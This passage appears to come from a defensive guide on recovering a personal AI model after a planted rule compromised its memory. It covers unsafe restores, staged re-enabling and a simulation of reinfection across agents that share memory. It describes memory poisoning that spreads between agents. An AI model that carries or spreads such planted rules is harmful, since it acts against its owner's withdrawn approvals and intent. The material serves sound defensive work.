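Restoring a backup can be unsafe even if the backup contains no planted rule. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds that software can restore every saved state correctly and still leave an agent insecure, because the conditions that made the state safe may no longer hold. For example, a restored assistant might have an approval that its owner has since withdrawn. Matsuoka advises keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration.

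**Switching it back on.** The assistant should get new credentials and start in the test account, where the owner repeats the permission tests and replays the incident. The owner can then let it read recent mail, then draft messages and, if the owner still wants this, send them. Other devices or assistants that shared its memory should stay disconnected until somebody has checked them too.

Zhang and colleagues modelled 40,000 connected agents, each in contact with five others. They projected that even if owners cleaned half of the compromised agents in every round of contact, between 37% and 58% would still carry the rule, because cleaned agents would keep picking it up again. The model is a simplification, but the same reinfection could happen between one person's laptop and phone if the two devices synchronise the assistant's memory.

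The incident should also become a permanent test case, as *SoK* recommends, so that the owner can rerun it after every change to the model, memory or tools.
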